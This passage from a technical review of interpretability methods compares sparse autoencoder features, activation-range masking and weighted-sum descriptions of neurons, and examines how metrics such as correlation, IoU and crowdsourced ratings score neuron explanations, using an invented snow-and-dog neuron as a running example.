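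Groups also can't represent a concept that depends on the difference between neurons' activations. The two brightness neurons have similar top patches, so NeurFlow would probably put them in one group. If their maxima are equal, the group's score for a snow picture is $\sqrt{(b+1)b}$ divided by the maximum. A dog picture of the same brightness gets the same score, because swapping the two activations doesn't change their product. NeurFlow is better suited to concepts that several neurons each represent than to those represented only by the relation between neurons.

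### Sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders can represent such relations. A common version takes a layer's activations $h$ and computes a longer list of feature activations $f$. It then uses these to reconstruct $h$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features:

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

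The penalty pushes most feature activations to zero on any given input. Each feature's activation is computed from a weighted combination of neurons. Unlike principal components, features can outnumber the neurons and don't have to be at right angles to one another.

Three features are enough to describe the two brightness neurons exactly:

| Feature | How to compute it | What it adds to neurons 1 and 2 |
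|---|---|---|
| Brightness | $(h_1 + h_2)/2$ | $(1, 1)$ |
| Snow | $\max(0, h_1 - h_2)$ | $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ |
| Dog | $\max(0, h_2 - h_1)$ | $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ |

For a snow picture, the brightness feature is $b + \tfrac12$ and the snow feature is 1. Together they give $b + 1$ for neuron 1 and $b$ for neuron 2, which match the neurons' actual activations. The snow feature is active on every snow picture and nothing else, so its top-k set correctly identifies its concept.

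Training might not find this solution, however. Leaving out the snow and dog features would increase the average squared error by only 0.1, compared with a total variance of about 18 for the two neurons. If the penalty were strong, the autoencoder could reach a lower loss by dropping both features and keeping only brightness. Like principal components, autoencoders can lose a concept that has little effect on the activations, even if later layers depend on it.

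In practice, autoencoders find many more features than there are neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied an autoencoder to a one-layer transformer and split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, according to Anthropic's summary of the paper. Principal component analysis could have found at most 512.

*Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* compared features learned in this way with neurons and principal components, using OpenAI's method for writing and scoring descriptions. The sparse features did best. The paper tested between 40 and 150 features of each kind. It used the leading principal components, so the result does not come from testing components that explain little variance. Principal components had an advantage over neurons in AlexNet, but this comparison suggests that they are not the best choice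 of direction.

### Weak activations of features

Researchers who describe a unit other than the single neuron still have to choose which inputs to look at, and they often choose those that activate it most strongly. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* did this in a small user study of two features from a vision model, one for leafless branches and one for bodies of water. The 21 participants worked out each feature's concept from five of the images that activated it most, then used that concept to predict how strongly parts of other images would activate the feature.

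Bricken and colleagues also examined the weaker activations of a few features, including one that responds to Arabic script. Almost all of the text that activated this feature most strongly was Arabic, but much of the text that activated it most weakly was not.

As with the noisy snow detector, this pattern can arise without a second concept. When a concept is rare, even a low share of correct inputs can be strong evidence that a feature still tracks it. Suppose 0.1 per cent of all tokens are Arabic, but 20 per cent of the tokens that weakly activate a feature are. The odds that a token is Arabic then rise about 250-fold, from 1:999 to 1:4. The weak activations therefore shouldn't be dismissed as noise, even though four out of five are on tokens that aren't Arabic.

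Researchers can partly account for this by basing descriptions on examples from the whole activation range. To describe sparse autoencoder features, EleutherAI gave a model either only the strongest examples or examples from each quantile of the feature's activations (equal-sized groups from weakest to strongest). Using only the strongest examples produced narrower descriptions that mainly fitted the top of the range. Using all the quantiles produced descriptions that covered more of the range but sometimes fitted the strongest activations less well.

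The results of quantile sampling depend on what counts as an activation. The snow-and-dog neuron responds faintly to 9,360 of its 10,000 images. If these responses count as activations and the images are split into ten quantiles of 1,000, nine quantiles contain only faint responses, and the top one contains 40 snow pictures, 600 dog pictures and 360 others. A researcher who draws four images at random from each quantile has an 85 per cent chance of seeing no snow, the concept that activates the neuron most.

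Leaving out the faint responses first largely solves the problem. The top quantile would then contain 40 snow pictures and 24 dog pictures, and the other nine would contain only dogs, so sampling four images from each would usually reveal both concepts. Sparse autoencoders do much of this filtering automatically, because most of a feature's activations are exactly zero. For neurons that are rarely inactive, it would be safer to divide the activation range into equal steps than to divide the images into equal groups. Snow, dogs and the faint responses would each fall in a separate step if the range from 0.3 to 9 were divided into ten, and a sample from each step would include all three.

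Neither way of sampling measures a feature's sensitivity, which is the share of inputs with the concept that activate it, because both draw only from inputs that activate the feature. The noisy snow detector, for example, reaches its highest activations almost only on snow pictures, but on very few of them. Such a feature could have an excellent description and still be a poor way to find snow. To measure its sensitivity, researchers would have to collect snow pictures without using the feature and count how many activate it.

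### Activation ranges for features

Haider and colleagues applied range masking to sparse autoencoder features as well as neurons. It suppressed the target class about as well as masking whole features did, but harmed the other classes less and raised perplexity much less. This could mean that many features still mix concepts, since masking only part of a feature's range should have little advantage if each feature represented exactly one class. But as with neurons, changing fewer activations could by itself explain the advantage.

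The usual range of 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean also works less well for sparse features. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on a fraction $p$ of a class's texts and 0 on the rest. Its mean is $10p$, and its standard deviation is $10\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. If $p$ is 0.1, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 3, so the range runs from −6.5 to 8.5. Every active text then lies outside the range, and masking the range changes nothing because the activations inside it are already zero. This happens whenever $p$ is below about 14 per cent. NeuronLens selects features with high average activation for a class, which should exclude many such cases. For the rest, calculating the mean and standard deviation from only the non-zero activations would give a more sensible range.

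## Scoring descriptions over the whole range

A description written from a neuron's strongest inputs will usually score well if the test uses only those inputs. For the invented snow-and-dog neuron, "snow" fits all of the top 20 images and "dog" fits none. Over all 10,000 images, however, the neuron's activation correlates at 0.85 with the presence of a dog and only 0.52 with the presence of snow, so the choice of test largely determines which description scores higher.

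### Recall and precision

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues put 18 measures of a description's quality into a common notation. Two of the simplest are recall and precision. Let $A$ be the inputs that activate the neuron above some cutoff, and $C$ the inputs that show the described concept. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|C|}$$

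Recall is the share of the neuron's active inputs that the description fits. Precision is the neuron's sensitivity to the concept, the share of inputs fitting the description that activate it. (Researchers who treat the neuron as a classifier for the concept swap the two names.)

In the usual human test, raters look at the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and say whether the description fits them. This measures only recall, because the raters never see an input outside $A$ and can't find out whether the concept also appears in thousands of inputs that don't activate the neuron. The description "photograph" would get perfect recall for almost any neuron in an image network. Precision, on the other hand, doesn't penalize descriptions that are too narrow. If a neuron activates on all dogs and cats, "dog" has perfect precision even though it leaves out the cats.

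Intersection over union penalises both mistakes, but it still needs a cutoff, and for the invented neuron the cutoff determines the winner:

| Images counted as active | "Snow": recall | "Snow": precision | "Snow": IoU | "Dog": recall | "Dog": precision | "Dog": IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 100% | 50% | 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Top 50 | 80% | 100% | 0.80 | 20% | 2% | 0.02 |
| Top 640 | 6% | 100% | 0.06 | 94% | 100% | 0.94 |

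### Two sanity checks

Oikarinen and colleagues reason that a good measure should give a lower score to a description that is too narrow or too broad. Their Missing Labels Test randomly deletes half the labels from a neuron's correct concept. Their Extra Labels Test adds labels to random inputs until the concept has twice as many. A measure passes if its score drops noticeably for more than 90 per cent of neurons in both tests. They ran the tests on real neurons and similar units from vision and language models, and on simulated neurons that match a concept exactly.

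Only five of the 18 measures clearly passed. The table gives the share of real neurons for which the score dropped.

| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | Fails |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100% | Fails |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fails |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fails |
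| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Passes |
| AUPRC (area under the precision–recall curve) | 95.6% | 99.5% | Passes |
| F1 (harmonic mean of precision and recall) | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |

Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a neuron activates on exactly the inputs that show a concept, and these make up one input in 1,000. If random extra labels double the number of inputs labeled with the concept, accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.999, because the labels are still correct for nearly all the inputs that don't show it. IoU falls to 0.5 and correlation to 0.71.

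PRISM's two scores are an inverse AUC and a mean activation difference, so neither reliably penalises a description for being too narrow. One reason to use such measures with generated texts is that the comparison texts may also contain the concept without being labelled for it. A measure sensitive to missing labels would then mark down a correct description.

Scoring a description on a mix of the strongest inputs and random ones, as Bills and colleagues did for GPT-2, can still miss part of the neuron's range. Suppose a researcher scores "snow" on the invented neuron's five strongest images and five random ones. There is a 73 per cent chance that the random images include no dogs, in which case "snow" gets a correlation of 1. If they include one dog, it still gets 0.97.

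In a further experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons whose concepts they already knew, such as output neurons, and checked whether each measure scored correct descriptions above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation did best at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, while recall scored 0.67. Cosine similarity also has a defect because adding a constant to all of a neuron's activations can greatly change the score.

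Passing these checks is only a minimum requirement. IoU passes both, yet it can score either "snow" or "dog" far higher than the other, depending on the cutoff. Tests on neurons with one known concept also can't establish which measure works best for a neuron that responds to different things at different strengths.

### What correlation favours

For a concept that an image either shows or doesn't, the correlation with a neuron's activation simplifies to

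$$\rho = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma}\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the neuron's mean activations with and without the concept, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its activations, and $p$ is the share of images that show the concept. The first factor measures how strongly the neuron responds, and the second depends only on how common the concept is.

For the invented neuron, the first factor is 8.2 for snow and 3.6 for dogs. The second is 0.06 for snow and 0.24 for dogs, a large enough difference to give dogs the higher correlation. With 600 snow pictures and 40 dog pictures, the same neuron would have a correlation of 0.99 with snow and 0.10 with dogs. If the set kept its 600 dog pictures and snow pictures replaced some of the others, "snow" would have the higher correlation once there were just over 100 snow pictures.

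Correlation measures how well a description predicts a neuron's activations on a particular dataset. This is reasonable if the dataset resembles what the network will process, but much less so if the dataset is artificially balanced, as ImageNet's validation set is with its 50 images per class.

Correlation still takes strong activations into account, because it depends on squared distances from the mean. Each snow picture contributes about six times as much to the invented neuron's variance as each dog picture. Snow pictures make up 0.4 per cent of the images but account for 27 per cent of the variance.

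Pearson correlation also favours responses that rise in a straight line. Suppose pictures vary evenly from no snow to all snow, and a neuron switches on only when snow fills at least nine-tenths of the picture. The amount of snow determines the activation, but the correlation is only 0.52. Spearman's rank correlation is better suited to smooth curves, but it fails both sanity checks because its value depends mostly on inputs that neither activate the neuron nor show the concept.

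The choice of test matters when comparing definitions, because a test based on correlation suits weighted sums much as a test on the strongest images suits top-k descriptions.

### Asking people about more than the strongest images

All the measures that pass require labels showing which inputs contain the concept, including inputs that barely activate the neuron. Getting these labels from people is expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the published version of *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimates that having three raters label ImageNet's 50,000 validation images for one description of one neuron would cost about $600.

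Labelling only a random sample takes less work but often fails for rare concepts. A random sample of 180 of the invented neuron's 10,000 images would contain no snow nearly half the time, making it impossible to estimate the correlation for "snow". Rater errors are another problem. The researchers estimate that their raters, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, were wrong 23 per cent of the time. At that rate, one rater who labelled all 10,000 images would correctly mark about 31 snow pictures and wrongly mark about 2,300 others.

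The researchers address the first problem with importance sampling, which picks informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. A correlation is the average of $\bar a(x)\,\bar c(x)$ over all images, where $\bar a$ is the neuron's activation and $\bar c$ the concept's presence, each rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimate varies least if each image's chance of selection is proportional to the size of its contribution:

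$$q^*(x) \propto |\bar a(x)\,\bar c(x)|$$

$\bar c$ is unknown until the raters finish, so the researchers first estimate it with SigLIP, a model that matches text to images. Four-fifths of the sampling follows this estimate and one-fifth is uniform, so every image has some chance of being selected. The researchers then weight each image by its probability of selection under random sampling divided by its probability under this scheme.

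If SigLIP recognised snow perfectly, about 76 per cent of the draws for "snow" on the invented neuron would be snow pictures, compared with 0.4 per cent in a random sample. Each snow picture would then count about 1/190 as much as it would in a random sample.

How much importance sampling helps depends on how well SigLIP detects the neuron's concept. With 180 images per neuron, it reduced the average error in the correlation from 68 to 9 per cent for the ResNet-50 neurons whose concepts SigLIP detected almost perfectly. Where SigLIP did little better than chance, the error was 27 per cent with or without importance sampling.

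For the second problem, they use Bayes' rule to combine the ratings. If $y$ of $m$ raters say that an image shows the concept, each rater is wrong with probability $\eta$, and the probability before any ratings is $\pi$, the odds that the concept is present are

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\right)^{2y-m}$$

With $\eta = 0.23$ and $\pi = 0.05$, the formula gives only a 15 per cent probability that the concept is present when two of three raters say yes, though a majority vote would count it as present. If all three say yes, the probability is 66 per cent. The researchers tried both a fixed $\pi$ of 0.05 and SigLIP's estimate for each image.

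Oikarinen and colleagues report that importance sampling cuts the number of images needed about 13-fold, and that the Bayesian step cuts the number of ratings per image about threefold. Together, they reduced the estimated cost of the study roughly 40-fold, from $90,000 to $2,160.

### How the methods ranked

The study covered 100 random neurons in a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 in ViT-B/16. Three raters judged 180 images for each description. Oikarinen and colleagues compared the five methods that had done best in an automatic test, and cut the weighted sums and INVERT down to one concept each. The two newcomers are Describe-and-Dissect, in which a language model writes descriptions based on the strongest images, and MAIA, a language-model agent that can also create and edit images to test its ideas. *Beyond Top Activations* gives these average correlations:

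| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP estimate | ResNet-50, fixed 0.05 | ViT-B/16, SigLIP estimate | ViT-B/16, fixed 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, one concept | 0.180 | 0.126 | 0.245 | 0.102 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.136 | 0.102 | 0.157 | 0.093 |
| INVERT, one concept | 0.147 | 0.098 | 0.117 | 0.064 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.069 |
| MAIA | 0.099 | 0.088 | 0.126 | 0.056 |

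The weighted-sum method comes first in every column, but much of its lead depends on SigLIP, which it also used to choose its concepts. Using SigLIP's estimates in the Bayesian step as well may bias the labels towards SigLIP's output for each image. With the fixed value instead, the lead over CLIP-Dissect is not statistically significant in either network. The lead remained when SigLIP 2 replaced SigLIP in the Bayesian step, but SigLIP 2 is a newer model of the same family, so this is only weak evidence against such a bias.

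Oikarinen and colleagues think the weighted-sum method won because it was the only one optimised for the entire range of activations. I am not sure this is right, because INVERT also uses every activation. It chooses the label whose images the neuron best ranks above all the rest, and it did worse on average than CLIP-Dissect, which uses only the top hundred images. Their account of the language-model methods is more convincing. They say these methods focus on strong activations, which makes the descriptions too specific, and that the quality varies a lot between neurons.

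In a separate test that did not rely on correlation with the original activations, the researchers used each method's descriptions to find ResNet-50 neurons that could recognise classes from other datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, neurons found with the weighted-sum method had an average AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.763 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.751 for INVERT and 0.697 for Describe-and-Dissect. On the scene dataset Places365, the top two methods scored almost the same, at 0.727 and 0.726.

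None of the methods scored well, though a few ViT-B/16 neurons had correlations above 0.5, including one for mountain goats. Some of the low scores may be due to disagreement among the raters, who agreed only slightly more often than chance on ViT-B/16. Even with perfect ratings, a low score could mean either that the description is bad or that no short description fits the neuron. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, raise the same problem with scoring sparse autoencoder features through their descriptions.

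### Errors in GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2

Bills and colleagues based each simulation score on a few excerpts, half of them chosen for strong activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8.

To measure precision, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each neuron's description and put each into a sentence. The neurons activated on 64 per cent of these. To measure recall, GPT-3.5 judged whether the descriptions covered phrases that had activated the neurons in a large body of text, and they covered 50 per cent. A neuron described as "days of the week", for example, failed to activate on a sentence about Thursday but did activate on one about Philadelphia.

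Huang and colleagues explain how a description with such errors can still get a high simulation score. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and its description says "2000 and 2001". The description's precision is about 50 per cent if the test contains both years equally often. But if one excerpt in 1,000 mentions 2001, five random excerpts have a 0.5 per cent chance of including 2001, so the description will nearly always get a perfect score.

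The recall figure is probably a stricter measure than it looks, because Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero. By that standard, the invented neuron is active on all 10,000 images, and even "snow or dog" has a recall of only 6.4 per cent. Some of the 50 per cent of activations that the descriptions miss may be faint ones with no nameable concept. A cutoff above zero could only lower the 64 per cent precision, so that figure doesn't have the same problem.

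Their results also depend on how a reader interprets the words. One description reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. More than 30 per cent of the published descriptions contain the phrase "related to".

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the described neurons affect GPT-2's output. They gave the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced some of its neurons' activations with those from the same prompt with 2000 instead of 2023. If those neurons encode the year, the model should now answer 2001. Other tasks involved converting units, changing the tense of verbs and naming capital cities.

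For each concept, they replaced a growing share of the neurons, starting with those whose descriptions mentioned it and had the highest scores. On most tasks, this changed the output no more than replacing random neurons did. The exception was numbers, where the effect was somewhat larger. Choosing neurons by how closely their activations followed the relevant words in the test inputs worked far better. In the first layer, the top 20 per cent of neurons by this measure accounted for 80 per cent of the effect.

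This is the most direct evidence against relying on descriptions of the strongest inputs when deciding which neurons to edit. It is weaker evidence against the top-k definition itself, because the better method used activations on the test inputs, while GPT-4's descriptions came from unrelated text. Huang and colleagues also found no task on which replacing a single neuron changed the answer in the expected way, so even a perfect description of one neuron might have failed.

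### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would score every definition on the same neurons. The crowdsourced study did this for five methods but left out the formulas for activation ranges. The automatic test covered all the neurons for weighted sums, but for formulas that used 15 concepts it covered only 984 of ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons and 422 of ViT-B/16's 3,072. Haider and colleagues tested NeuronLens on language models, for which no comparable test of weighted sums exists.

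The descriptions should also be equally long and draw on the same vocabulary. The crowdsourced study kept them equally long by allowing one concept each, but this removes most of what the rival definitions add. A weighted sum with one concept is just a label, and one concept isn't enough for a description that uses a separate concept for each range. A better comparison would allow every method the same number of concepts, say five.

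The test inputs need to come from the whole range and play no part in writing the descriptions. Oikarinen and Weng's simulation scores meet this standard. The crowdsourced study doesn't fully meet it, because most of its methods generated descriptions using the same ImageNet validation images that the raters judged. For language-model features, EleutherAI's detection test mixes active examples from each tenth of the activation range with 20 random inactive ones, and a model identifies which examples match the description. But 20 inactive examples are too few to catch many overly broad descriptions. If a description wrongly covers 1 per cent of all text, there is an 82 per cent chance that none of the 20 will reveal the error.

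A single score over the whole range can still hide where a description fails, so researchers should also report prediction errors for separate parts of the range. With the best possible rescaling, "dog" predicts the invented neuron's activation exactly on dog pictures but is off by 8.7 on snow, while "snow" is exact on snow and off by 3.5 on dogs. Separate correlations within each part of the range would be misleading, because among the 640 images with activations above 1, "dog" has a correlation of −1 with the neuron's activation.

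The last requirement is a causal test that applies equally to all the definitions. Oikarinen and Weng's ablation score is a good candidate because it works with any description that predicts an activation, but nobody seems to have applied it to formulas for separate ranges or to NeuronLens. Range masking and the interventions on GPT-2 are also causal tests, but they use different models and measure different effects, so we can't use their results to rank the definitions.
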